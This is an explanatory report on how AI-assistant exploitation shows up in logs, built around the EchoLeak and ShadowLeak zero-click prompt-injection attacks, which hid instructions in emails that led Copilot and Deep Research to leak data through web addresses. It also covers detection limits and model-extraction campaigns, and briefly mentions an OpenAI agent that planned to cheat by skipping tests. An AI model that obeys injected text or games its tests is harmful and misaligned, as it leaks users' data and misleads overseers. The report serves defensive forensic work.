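# Detecting AI model exploitation in logs: why the same vulnerability is visible in one system and leaves no trace in another

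## What an AI system records and who holds the records

Investigators use logs, the records that computer systems write as they run, to find out whether someone has attacked an AI system, how the attack worked and what it reached, much as they do after an ordinary computer break-in. AI assistants complicate this work because an attacker can steer them with plain text, and the assistant then acts through the victim's own account and permissions. The same vulnerability may leave a clear trail in one company's logs and no trace in another's, because companies differ in what they record, who holds the records and how long the holder keeps them.

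A log is a time-stamped record of events that a system writes as it runs. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks", and its draft *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023) extends this to all of an organisation's computing assets. An audit log is a log that an organisation keeps to show who accessed or changed what, for security and legal purposes. Retention is how long a holder keeps a record before deleting or overwriting it. Both NIST definitions refer to a single organisation, but an AI assistant usually involves more than one.

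Many AI assistants let a language model use outside software, such as a browser, a mailbox or a database. Each request by the model to use that software is a tool call. An assistant that uses tool calls to work through a task is an agent, and the linked record of one run (inputs, model outputs, tool calls and their results) is an execution trace. In OpenAI's developer interface, for instance, an agent session produces one event when a turn begins, more as items and text arrive, and another when the turn ends. The developer can retrieve the saved items later. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such records and describes them as semi-structured, meaning that the logging framework fixes the hierarchy and the labels, while the user's questions, the retrieved documents and the model's messages are mostly free text.

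The free text in these records can contain an important attack called indirect prompt injection, which places instructions for the model in material it reads as data, such as an email or a web page. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant and code-completion engines, at a time when most people assumed that only the user could prompt the model. They argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions. An investigator therefore has to look for hostile text that arrived as ordinary mail, and for harmful actions under the account of a user who never asked for them.

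### One request and five places to record it

Suppose an employee asks the company's AI assistant to find the latest email from a supplier and check the delivery date on the supplier's website. The employee types the request on a laptop, and the browser sends it over the company network to the assistant's provider. The provider's servers retrieve the relevant messages from the mail provider. The model reads the employee's request and the emails together and produces output that includes a tool call for the supplier's web page. Software executes the call by sending a web request to the supplier's server. The server returns the page, the model writes its answer, and the laptop displays the answer.

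An observation point is a place where someone can record such activity. This request has five, and the table lists what each could record. What each actually records depends on settings, licences and the record holder's choices.

| Step | User's device | Company network | Assistant's provider | Mail provider | Receiving web server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User prompt | The text, if monitoring software captures it | Time, destination and volume; the text only if the company decrypts traffic | Full text, account, time | Nothing | Nothing |
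| 2. Retrieval of emails | Nothing | Nothing | The query and the messages returned | Which messages, through which application | Nothing |
| 3. Model output | Nothing | Nothing | Output and any reasoning text | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4. Tool call | Only if the tool runs on the device | Only if the tool runs on the device | Tool, arguments, result | Nothing, unless the tool acts on the mailbox | Nothing |
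| 5. Outgoing web request | Only if the device sends it | Only if the device sends it | Only if the provider's servers send it | Nothing | Address requested, time, sender's network address |
| 6. Answer shown | The displayed text, if monitoring software captures it | Time and volume; the text only if the company decrypts traffic | Full text | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who controls the record | User or employer | Employer | Provider, which decides what customers may view | Mail provider, which lets the customer's administrators search part of it | Owner of the site, who in an attack may be the attacker |

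The table applies to an assistant that runs on its provider's servers. If the assistant ran on the laptop instead, the retrieval and the tool call would happen on the device and the company network, where the employer could record both.

Steps 4 and 5 depend on where the tool runs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for how software reports its activity, distinguishes tools that the user's application executes from tools that run on the agent's side. The employee would probably not notice the difference, since the answer looks the same, but it affects where the employer can find records in an investigation. If the laptop sent the web request, the company's own equipment may hold a record of it. If the provider's servers sent it, the company has to ask the provider.

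The mail provider's record of step 2 is fairly new for some assistants. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced an entry for each time the Gemini assistant reads Gmail messages on a user's behalf, with Gemini named as the application. For outside applications that a user has authorised, Google's *OAuth log events* describes an entry for each call that records the application, the method it called and the size of the response in bytes. Google supplies these entries only in certain editions, so a customer on a cheaper edition can have less evidence of the same assistant reading the same mailbox.

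When one company supplies both the assistant and the mailbox, as Google does here, it controls two of the five records. More often, the records are divided among more parties. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose a design for keeping evidence about systems of many agents. They point out that legal duties to keep records assume an operator controls its own logs, but that no party holds the whole record when agents from several organisations act together. A milder form of this problem exists even when a single assistant reads a single mailbox.

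### Kinds of record

Content means the prompts and outputs. Metadata means facts about the exchange, such as its time, the account, the model's name and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Content is bulky and sensitive, and metadata is much less so. OpenTelemetry therefore recommends recording token counts and tells developers of logging software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in. Sentry, a commercial monitoring tool, records prompts and responses unless the developer turns this off. If two teams built the same agent and kept the default settings, one using OpenTelemetry and the other Sentry, they could hold quite different evidence about the same attack.

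Microsoft's audit log for its Copilot assistant records only part of each interaction. Each entry lists the user, the time, the application and references to the emails and files that Copilot accessed, but it identifies the prompt and response only by number. For Security Copilot, a product for security staff, Microsoft provides the text of prompts and responses through a separate tool, and says investigators need the right permissions and policies in place to view it. An administrator who searches only the audit log can learn that a conversation took place and which emails and files it drew on, but has to look elsewhere for what the user typed.

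For tool calls, OpenTelemetry recommends recording the tool's name but leaves its arguments and results as opt-in. In the supplier example, a trace with those defaults would show when a browsing tool ran but not the address it opened, which an investigator would need to tell the supplier's site from an attacker's.

Identity and administrative records cover sign-ins, new users, newly authorised applications and changes of permission. They can explain why an assistant was able to reach a mailbox, but they can also omit important details. Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace* describes a login log that contains the sign-in but not the system that performed it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, in guidance for organisations that use language models, adds changes of model version and guardrails to this group, since an investigator may need to know which rules applied at the time.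 Network traffic records show destinations, times and volumes, and exist only along the route the traffic took.

The last kind of record is the reasoning text that some models write before they answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep a complete log of everything that enters and leaves an agent's components. It cites an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping tests, but cautions that such text does not always match the process that produced the answer, and that developers may be the only ones who hold it. Sardianos and colleagues are stricter. They would store an agent's account of its reasoning as an item that itself needs explaining, and give it no weight as proof of cause. That seems right for an agent under attack, because the injected instructions may have produced its reasoning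 text.

Who writes the record also matters. Wang and colleagues distinguish logging built into the agent's software, which has direct access to internal detail, from interception at a boundary such as a tool gateway, which captures only what crosses it. Sardianos and colleagues prefer recorders outside the agents' reach, because otherwise a compromised agent would write the evidence about itself. They would put these recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task handoffs.

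### Four conditions for finding an exploit

An exploit has to meet four conditions before anyone can find it in records. Each has a characteristic way of failing.

1. The exploit has an effect at some observation point. Failure: an attacker downloads a mailbox, disconnects and reads the messages offline, which Microsoft says its mailbox auditing cannot cover.
2. A system records the effect. Failure: a company had audit logging switched off during the incident, and, as NVISO notes in *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025), switching it on later does not bring the events back.
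3. The holder keeps the record, and an investigator can link it to the others. Failure: an agent cites its source as "in-3", and nothing in the saved files ties that label to a particular input, a problem that *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) examines.
4. Someone examines the record and can recognise the exploit in it. Failure: the entries exist and nobody opens them, which is how CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a post on a consultant's blog, describes many readers' use of Copilot's audit log.

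The conditions apply separately to each effect of an attack, and one attack can have several effects. In the offline mailbox case, reading the messages leaves no trace, but downloading them may. Microsoft records bulk downloads made through the desktop version of Outlook, with one entry per folder rather than per message, and advises investigators to assume that the attacker has everything in the folder. The first condition therefore holds for the download but not for the reading, and the investigator can only establish an upper limit on the damage.

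Logging coverage, the share of security-relevant events that a deployment records, measures the second condition. The third condition requires both that records are kept long enough to be examined and that they include the links needed to trace what happened. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after answering unless the law requires it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* illustrates the need for links with an automated bank transfer. A tool log can establish which account number the agent submitted, but showing where that number came from requires an identifier binding, the saved link between a label used in the run and the exact record it named. Similarly, the Isle of Man centre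 recommends session and correlation numbers so that entries from different systems can be matched to one piece of activity.

Software often handles the recognition that the fourth condition requires. Microsoft's Copilot entries include a flag for an injection attack found in a document or email that Copilot accessed, and another for an attempt by the user to get round the model's rules. A detector sets both flags, so an attack it missed would be logged as "false", and an analyst who filtered for flagged entries would not see it.

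Whether each condition is met also depends on who holds the records. In the supplier example, a harmful web request from the provider's servers could meet all four conditions for the provider's security staff but fail the first for the employer, because the request never passed through the employer's equipment. The claim "It left no trace" is incomplete unless the person making it says whose records they searched. Even a thorough search that finds nothing may not show whether the record never existed or has since disappeared. Sardianos and colleagues propose that each operator publish a signed statement, before the system starts work, of what it will record and for how long, so that a court could later tell which had happened.

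### Detection and reconstruction

Detection means an alert in time to act, and forensic reconstruction means establishing afterwards what happened. Both need all four conditions, but at different times. Detection requires a person or program to recognise the exploit while it is under way, so the fourth condition is the urgent one. For reconstruction, an analyst can examine the records later, provided they are still retained. If records are kept for one month, an attack discovered after three months may be impossible to reconstruct.

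A log designed for detecting attacks may serve badly for investigating them, and vice versa. Google offers the simplest form of detection by letting administrators set rules that raise an alert when a chosen event appears in a log. Microsoft's record of opened emails is mainly for investigation, and the company says investigators typically use it after they have evicted the attacker. The record is meant to let an organisation show that a given message was not exposed. This matters under laws such as the US health-privacy act, which require an organisation to report a breach unless it can prove that none occurred. To keep the volume down, Microsoft groups openings within two minutes into one entry and drops most repeats within an hour. An investigator can still learn which messages the attacker opened, but often not how many times.

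Sardianos and colleagues propose using one record both to raise alarms and to investigate incidents. Each channel numbers its entries, so a missing number raises an alarm as soon as the next entry arrives, and investigators later receive the same numbered record. They leave open how to calibrate the warnings. They also divide the investigation into what happened, what caused it and who is accountable, each with its own standard of evidence. This division is useful even if the design is not adopted. In the supplier example, a complete list of tool calls might establish what happened by showing that the assistant opened an attacker's page. To learn whether an email caused it to do so, an investigator would also need the text of that email and evidence that the model had read it before making the call.

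## Two demonstrated attacks of the same kind that left traces in different places

In 2025 two security companies each showed that an attacker could steal company data by emailing an employee who used an AI assistant. Aim Security's attack, EchoLeak, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Radware's attack, ShadowLeak, targeted Deep Research, a mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT that gathers material and writes a report. Both attacks used indirect prompt injection. The companies call them "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

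EchoLeak and ShadowLeak exploited the same underlying weakness but differed in which machine sent the data out. EchoLeak was a client-side leak, meaning that the user's own device or browser made the outgoing request that carried the data. In ShadowLeak, a service-side leak, the AI provider's servers made that request. An employer would therefore have had different evidence of each attack.

### How EchoLeak worked

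Before answering a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history and gives the model whatever seems relevant. Only employees can use it, but outsiders can send them email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own account, describes how an attacker could use such an email to extract confidential data. When the employee asks Copilot about a subject the email appears to cover, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The model follows the instructions in the email and writes an answer containing a reference to an image, with confidential data in the image's web address. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee's browser sends the data out as soon as it displays the answer.

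The route of that request affects who could have recorded it. Microsoft allowed the Copilot page to load images only from a list of approved domains, which stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly. Aim found that a Microsoft Teams address on the list would fetch content from other addresses, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on published material, states that the attacker's log would show a request from either Microsoft's servers or the victim's network address. Microsoft's servers seem more likely, because the case study also says that the Teams service did the fetching.

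Aim had first built versions that needed more from the employee. In one, the employee had to click a link. In another, the request went through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, and the employee had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Ravia does not discuss what these versions would leave in logs, but they would probably have been easier to find, even though they targeted the same product. Clicking a link sends the browser straight to the attacker's domain, and the company's web traffic records can capture that visit. Accepting an invitation is an action by a named employee.

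The employee would have noticed little. According to Reddy and Gujral, the theft looked like a broken image or link, and the answer did not mention the email behind it. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as reading the email in the background, whereas Ravia describes Copilot as retrieving it in response to a question. The difference matters to an investigator because, in Ravia's first-hand account, every theft coincided with a question from the employee. Copilot's audit log should then have an entry for that moment, although Copilot has not always written one.

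### How ShadowLeak worked

A Deep Research user can connect a Gmail account and let the agent browse the web during the same task. *ShadowLeak*, Radware's account of its own research, describes an attacker's email arriving in an inbox that also holds a genuine message containing personal information. When the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails, the agent reads both messages and follows the instructions hidden in the attacker's. It adds an employee's name and home address to a URL on the attacker's server and opens it. Because the browsing tool runs on OpenAI's servers, the request goes from OpenAI to the attacker without passing through the user's laptop or the employer's network.

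The researchers tested this by emailing themselves and collecting the data at an address they controlled (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI's safeguards blocked their early attempts. In some later attempts, the agent opened the attacker's address but left out the personal data. An investigator who found a visit to the attacker's server would therefore need the full address to show that any data had left.

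Radware reports a 100% success rate "in repeated tests" for the final version but does not give the number of tests. Its separate threat advisory, also titled *ShadowLeak* (2025), reports that a simpler version worked about half the time. These results show that the attack was practical, but they are too limited to estimate how often it would have worked on other people's mailboxes, with other emails and questions.

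### What each party could have recorded

The table covers both attacks at the five observation points from the supplier example. Entries marked "Stated" come from the researchers or the case study, and those marked "Inferred" are based on the route of the data or on ordinary logging practice. Much of the table is inferred because neither Aim nor Radware published log entries from the customer's side.

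| Observation point | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | Stated: the browser makes the request, and the user sees at most a broken image or link. Inferred: monitoring software could capture the full address, including the data. | Stated: the device does not make the request, and the screen shows no sign of the leak. Inferred: the user's question and the finished report may remain. |
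| Company network | Inferred: a connection to Microsoft Teams. The attacker's address and the data appear only if the company decrypts and records web traffic. | Stated: no outgoing request with the stolen data. Inferred: an ordinary ChatGPT session. |
| AI provider | Inferred: Microsoft could record the question, the retrieved email, the answer and the request from Teams to the attacker. | Stated: the request leaves from OpenAI's servers. Inferred: OpenAI could record the question, the emails, the tool call with its full address, and the result. |
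| Mail provider | Inferred: Microsoft could record the email's arrival and Copilot's access to it. | Inferred: Google could record the email's arrival and ChatGPT's access to the mailbox. |
| Receiving server | Stated: the requested address, including the data, and the sender's network address. | Stated: the requested address, including the data. Inferred: a sender's address belonging to OpenAI. |

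In EchoLeak, Microsoft ran the assistant, the mailbox and the Teams service that passed the request on, so its investigators could in principle have followed the attack from the email's arrival to the final request without another company's help. In ShadowLeak, Google could have recorded that ChatGPT read the mailbox, but not where the data went afterwards. OpenAI could have recorded both, because the emails passed through its model and the request left from its servers.

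The most direct proof that data arrived is on the receiving server. In both demonstrations the researchers controlled that server, so they could check whether the attack had worked. In a real attack the attacker would control it, and an investigator would be unlikely to see its logs unless the server was seized or the hosting company cooperated.

### Was ShadowLeak invisible?

Radware describes ShadowLeak as "invisible to local or enterprise defenses". More careful versions limit the claim to evidence "at the organization's boundary" (the advisory) or to the business customer's perspective (the researchers, quoted in The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). All three versions concern what the customer can see.

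The claim holds for the outgoing request because neither the employee's laptop nor the company network carried it. Better logging on the employer's equipment would therefore not have recorded it. Radware describes no test in which someone searched a company's logs after an attack, but the conclusion follows from where the browsing tool runs.

The employer would still have held a copy of the email that started the attack, though perhaps without knowing what it was. The email had to be in the inbox when the employee started Deep Research, and it would have stayed there unless someone deleted it. The employee could not see the instructions on the screen, but they were in the message's underlying code. Radware advises companies to clean incoming email before an agent reads it, which they can do only if they can inspect it.

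Such an email is hard to recognise. According to the advisory, conventional filters look for fixed patterns, but an attacker can word the same instruction in almost endless ways. EchoLeak got past Copilot's injection detector with an email that read like a message to a colleague. An investigator who already suspected a particular day or sender would have a much easier task than a filter that had to judge every incoming message.

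If the customer's edition of Google's software includes mailbox access records, they would show when ChatGPT read the mailbox and how much data it received. Investigators could use this to narrow down when the theft happened and roughly estimate the most mail the agent could have passed on. The records would not separate the theft from the employee's legitimate request, because the agent read the mail for both at once.

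The saved ChatGPT conversation is also worth checking. Radware writes that the interface showed no sign of the leak, but also that Deep Research lists the web links it used and that the researchers read parts of the model's reasoning while developing the attack. A victim might well have been unable to find the attacker's address in the links or the reasoning, but Radware does not discuss this.

The best evidence was probably on OpenAI's servers, because the browsing tool needed the complete address, including the stolen data, to make the request. The published accounts don't establish whether OpenAI kept that address or for how long. Radware refers to "unlogged actions" in its advisory, but it tested the service from outside and describes no access to OpenAI's internal logs, so its evidence supports that phrase only for the customer's records. Radware also recommends logging every action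 an agent takes, but a Deep Research customer could not do this alone because OpenAI runs the tools.

Finding the theft in OpenAI's records would still have taken some work. Deep Research routinely opens unfamiliar websites, so an unfamiliar address is weak evidence by itself. Searching for the stolen name could also fail, because the name might not appear in readable form. An analyst would have to compare the address with the emails the agent had just read, which is possible only if OpenAI kept both and can link them.

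Radware had a commercial reason to stress how little customers can see. Its account ends by inviting readers to try a product for protecting agents, and in its press release it warns companies against relying only on their AI vendor or on traditional security tools. This is a reason to read "invisible" narrowly, though it does not weaken the argument about the network route. The employer's devices and network had no record of the outgoing request, but the mailbox and OpenAI's servers may have held evidence of the attack.

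### How visible is a client-side leak?

Radware presents ShadowLeak as stealthier than EchoLeak, and SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* repeats the contrast between the routes the data took. EchoLeak's request started on the employee's device, so the employer might have recorded it, depending on what it logged.

A company that does not decrypt web traffic can see which domain a device contacted but not the full address. In EchoLeak, that domain belonged to Microsoft. No company device connected to the attacker's domain, which appeared only inside the full address that the browser sent to Teams, so searching the network log for it would have found nothing. To recover the full address, the company would have needed to decrypt the traffic or record browser activity on the device. If it exempted trusted Microsoft services from decryption, only the device recording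 would have worked.

The advisory partly acknowledges this, noting that EchoLeak's request could pass a company's controls on outgoing traffic because the Teams domain was trusted, although it wrongly places the attack in ChatGPT's interface. Reddy and Gujral rate several defences against EchoLeak and judge that monitoring outgoing traffic fails to stop zero-click theft. They did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments. Their rating concerns whether monitoring stops the theft, and a monitor that fails to block a request may still record it.

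Microsoft's list of approved domains kept the browser away from unknown servers, so an attack that got round it had to use a domain that looked harmless in a log. Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses that Deep Research could open, so ShadowLeak could go directly to an unfamiliar domain. That request did not pass through a company network, where it would have stood out more.

After Aim published its findings on 11 June 2025, a company that logged full web addresses could have searched its past traffic for requests to the Teams address that contained an outside address, and examined what else those requests carried. ShadowLeak's victims had no equivalent search to run on their own network records. Radware's comparison is therefore fair for companies that keep detailed web logs. The difference between the two attacks is much smaller for a company that records only domains,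 because it would have seen a routine connection to Microsoft in one case and to OpenAI in the other.

This applies to products other than Copilot. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which a model puts private data into a web address. Whether an employer can find such a leak in its logs depends on which domains each product lets the browser contact and how much of each address the employer records.

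### Had anyone used the flaws before?

Both attacks were proofs of concept, carried out to show that they would work. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked against a product in commercial use, and they report no known attacks on customers. But an attacker could have found either flaw earlier. The providers were best placed to check for this because they had records that their customers didn't.

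A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company had addressed EchoLeak "before our customers were impacted". Aim Security's *EchoLeak* also reports Microsoft's confirmation that no customers were affected, and a copy of Microsoft's advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) has "No" in the field for exploitation. None of these statements explains how Microsoft knew. It may have searched the Teams service's logs for suspicious requests, which would be good evidence, or it may only have received no reports of attacks, which would be much weaker evidence. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, includes the US cybersecurity agency CISA's assessment of exploitation as "none", but it doesn't describe a search of Microsoft's records either.

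In its statement to The Record, OpenAI thanked researchers for testing its systems and described its work on safeguards, but did not mention any search for earlier attacks. A Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen anyone exploit the ShadowLeak flaw. This is weak evidence that no one had, because by Radware's own reasoning the attack leaves almost nothing for an outsider to observe, so an outside security company would probably have missed it.

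Claims that thefts did occur need the same scrutiny. Radware later found ZombieAgent, another attack on ChatGPT, which used the assistant's memory and its links to other services. OpenAI patched it in December 2025. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) says data thefts had already happened by then, but the summary is AI-generated and isn't reliable evidence without a first-hand account of an actual theft.

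The late disclosure also limited what customers could check. Aim discovered EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and completed the fix that month. Customers learned of the flaw on 11 June, about five months after its discovery. By then, a company that kept its web logs for only 90 days would have had no records from January or February.

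According to Radware, it reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, the flaw was fixed in early August, and OpenAI acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its advisory on 18 September. Insurance Journal dates the fix to 3 September, but Radware's timeline is first-hand and more detailed, and SecurityWeek also puts the fix in early August. An investigator who relied on Insurance Journal's date would search about a month of records from after the attack had stopped working. One who started only when the advisory appeared would be six weeks past the fix, and logs kept for 30 days would no longer cover the vulnerable period.

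Customers might also need to know how they had configured the assistant at the time. Aim Security writes that organisations could set Copilot to ignore external emails, while Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Unless Microsoft settles the disagreement, a company that had set Copilot to ignore external emails cannot tell from the published accounts whether it was exposed.

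Customers also cannot settle such questions by experiment. The GCVE entry classes Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, which means it runs only on the provider's servers. Sophos' *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs* notes that Microsoft had already deployed the fix when it published its advisory, so customers had nothing to install. After an attack on ordinary software, an investigator can often install the old version on a test machine, repeat the attack and see which log entries it produces. Customers of Copilot and ChatGPT have no old version to install. Only Microsoft and OpenAI could recreate the vulnerable services and show what the two attacks would have left in their logs.

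## When an attack cannot be told from ordinary use: the theory

If Microsoft and OpenAI recreated the vulnerable services and ran the two attacks again, the new log entries would help an investigator only where they differed from those of an ordinary session. Probability theory sets the same limit on what human analysts and detection software can learn when attack entries and ordinary entries overlap.

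Logging software can write the same entries for two different runs of a system. If a company records only domains and times, its log might contain the same line for a ChatGPT session in which the agent summarised the day's email and for one in which it also sent personal data to an attacker, as in ShadowLeak. No analysis of that line alone can tell the two sessions apart, because any method would give the same answer for both, so the analyst needs another record.

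### A limit on every detector

More often, the logs from attacks and ordinary use only partly overlap. Let P be the probability distribution over logs during an attack, and Q the distribution during ordinary use. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of logs. It is 0 when every log is as likely in an attack as in ordinary use, and 1 when no log could come from both.

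A detector is a rule that picks out a set of logs and raises an alarm for them. Its true-positive rate is the probability of that set under P, and its false-positive rate is the probability of the same set under Q. The difference between the two rates is therefore one of the gaps just described, and it cannot exceed the largest of them:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance between P and Q

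If the distance is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of attacks must also raise an alarm on at least 60% of ordinary sessions. Better software cannot remove this limit. The best possible detector raises an alarm whenever a log is more probable under attack than in normal use, and it reaches the limit.

In a hypothetical example, a company logs two facts about each web address its AI agent opens: whether the domain is familiar and whether the address is long, as it might be if it carried stolen data.

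| Log entry | Ordinary sessions | Attacks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domain, short address | 60% | 10% | −50 |
| Familiar domain, long address | 20% | 10% | −10 |
| Unfamiliar domain, short address | 18% | 10% | −8 |
| Unfamiliar domain, long address | 2% | 70% | +68 |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.68. A detector that flags only the last row achieves this difference between its two rates, since it catches 70% of attacks and falsely flags 2% of ordinary sessions.

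Suppose the company now stops recording the length of the address to save space. The last two rows merge into one, "unfamiliar domain", which covers 20% of ordinary sessions and 80% of attacks. The distance falls to 0.60, because the −8 and the +68 now partly cancel. The best detector catches more attacks than before, but it raises false alarms on 20% of ordinary sessions instead of 2%. If the company also stops recording the domain, all sessions look alike and the distance is 0.

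Merging rows can cancel differences between attack and ordinary use or leave their total unchanged, but it can never increase that total. Anyone with the full log could produce the shorter version and apply whatever rule works on it, so the full log always allows a detector at least as good. The same holds for rounding, for grouping entries (as Microsoft does with emails opened within two minutes of each other) and for summaries written by software. Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality. It applies to the best possible detector, but a real analyst may well do worse with a longer log than with a short one that holds the right fields.

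Attackers and operators can both change the distance between an attack and ordinary use. An attacker can imitate ordinary use, as EchoLeak did by sending its request through a trusted Microsoft domain. An operator can also narrow what counts as ordinary. If an agent has no reason to open anything except ten supplier websites, an eleventh address is conspicuous. An unfamiliar address stands out less in Deep Research, which routinely opens unfamiliar sites.

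### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector can be nearly perfect by this measure and still produce alerts that are nearly all false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness more than the share of attacks it catches does. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are.

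On a service where 1 session in 100,000 is an attack, a million sessions contain about 10 attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary sessions will catch nearly all of them, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Staff therefore face roughly 1,010 alerts, of which about 1% are real. Most alerts are false because attacks are rare, even though the logs of attacks and ordinary sessions differ greatly. A detector this accurate requires a distance of at least 0.989 between the two.

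Catching the remaining 1% of attacks would add one true alert per ten million sessions. To make half the alerts true, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the later journal version of Axelsson's argument, warns that the necessary rate may be unattainable in some cases.

A second check can help if it draws on a different record. Suppose staff compare each alert with the mail provider's access log, and this confirms 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. That would leave about 9 real attacks and 10 false alarms, which one person could work through. The calculation assumes that the two checks err independently. If both rely on the same field, the second may repeat the first's errors.

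Investigators usually examine cases where an attack is more likely than it is across all the users a detector watches. If they already have grounds to put the chance of an attack on a particular mailbox at 10%, the same alert raises it to about 99%. This is one reason an alert that staff reasonably ignored in March may be convincing in June, if the company still has it.

### What an empty log is worth

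The same arithmetic applies when a search finds nothing. Suppose again that investigators put the chance of an attack at 10%, and that an innocent session never leaves a suspicious entry. A log is "empty" if it contains no entry pointing to an attack, and "coverage" is the chance that this attack would have left such an entry.

If 100 of 1,000 such cases are attacks, then with 95% coverage, 95 attacks leave an entry and 5 do not. The investigators see 905 empty logs, 5 of which come from attacks, so an empty log lowers the chance of an attack from 10% to about 0.6%. With 20% coverage, 80 attacks leave no entry, so after an equally thorough search an empty log lowers the chance only to 80 in 980, or about 8%.

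| Coverage | Chance of an attack after an empty log |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

In practice, it is hard to know which row applies. A company may record 95% of security-relevant events and still miss every instance of one type of attack. For example, a company's network log did not cover ShadowLeak's outgoing request, so investigators could not have used an empty log to tell whether the attack had happened.

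Short retention also reduces coverage. If a log would catch 95% of attacks but the company keeps it for only 30 days, and the attack could have happened at any time in the past 90, the effective coverage is about 32%. An empty log then lowers the chance of an attack to about 7%. Reporting the 95% figure without the retention period greatly overstates the certainty that the evidence supports.

If a system writes an entry for every session, a missing entry suggests a fault or a deletion. The numbered entries that Sardianos and colleagues propose would make such gaps easy to see.

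### Copying a model through permitted queries

In model extraction, someone copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers to many queries, usually to train another model on them. AI developers call this kind of training distillation, and it is often legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its Claude models without permission. Each of a competitor's queries may be one that any customer could send, and the provider's servers answer it as they should, so the evidence has to come from many queries taken together.

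Suppose a certain type of request makes up 1% of an ordinary customer's queries and 5% of an extractor's. For a single query, the distance is 0.04, so a detector can barely improve on guessing. Over 1,000 queries, the ordinary customer sends about 10 requests of that type and the extractor about 50. If the queries are independent, an alarm set at 30 such requests catches more than 99% of extractors and almost never goes off for ordinary customers. An extractor can prevent this by sending one query from each of 1,000 accounts. Each account is then as hard to judge as a single query, and the provider has to work out which accounts belong together.

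*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), an early detector, analyzed each account's queries separately. It measured how far each new query lay from earlier ones and raised an alarm when the distances stopped following the bell-shaped curve expected from ordinary users. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues reported that it detected every extraction attack known at the time, with no false alarms.

Later attacks evaded PRADA. *D-ADD* (2025) describes a test in which the attacker queried a model for reading handwritten digits with pictures from a standard collection of clothing images. PRADA could not reliably distinguish these queries from ordinary ones by the distances between them. The images themselves were strong evidence of an attack, since a customer has no obvious reason to send pictures of clothing to a digit reader, but PRADA lost that evidence by reducing the queries to distances. *D-ADD*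 presents a rival defence, so its authors had a reason to look for weaknesses in PRADA, but this weakness follows from PRADA's own assumption that malicious queries lie unusual distances apart.

Providers reported much larger campaigns in 2026. Google described one that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives figures for two later cases, one reported by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. The last column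 of the table is calculated by division.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Gemini, reported February 2026 | Over 100,000 | Not given | – |
| Against Claude, three companies, reported February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Against Claude, Moonshot, ten days, reported September 2026 | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Against OpenAI's models, 24–25 July 2026 | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

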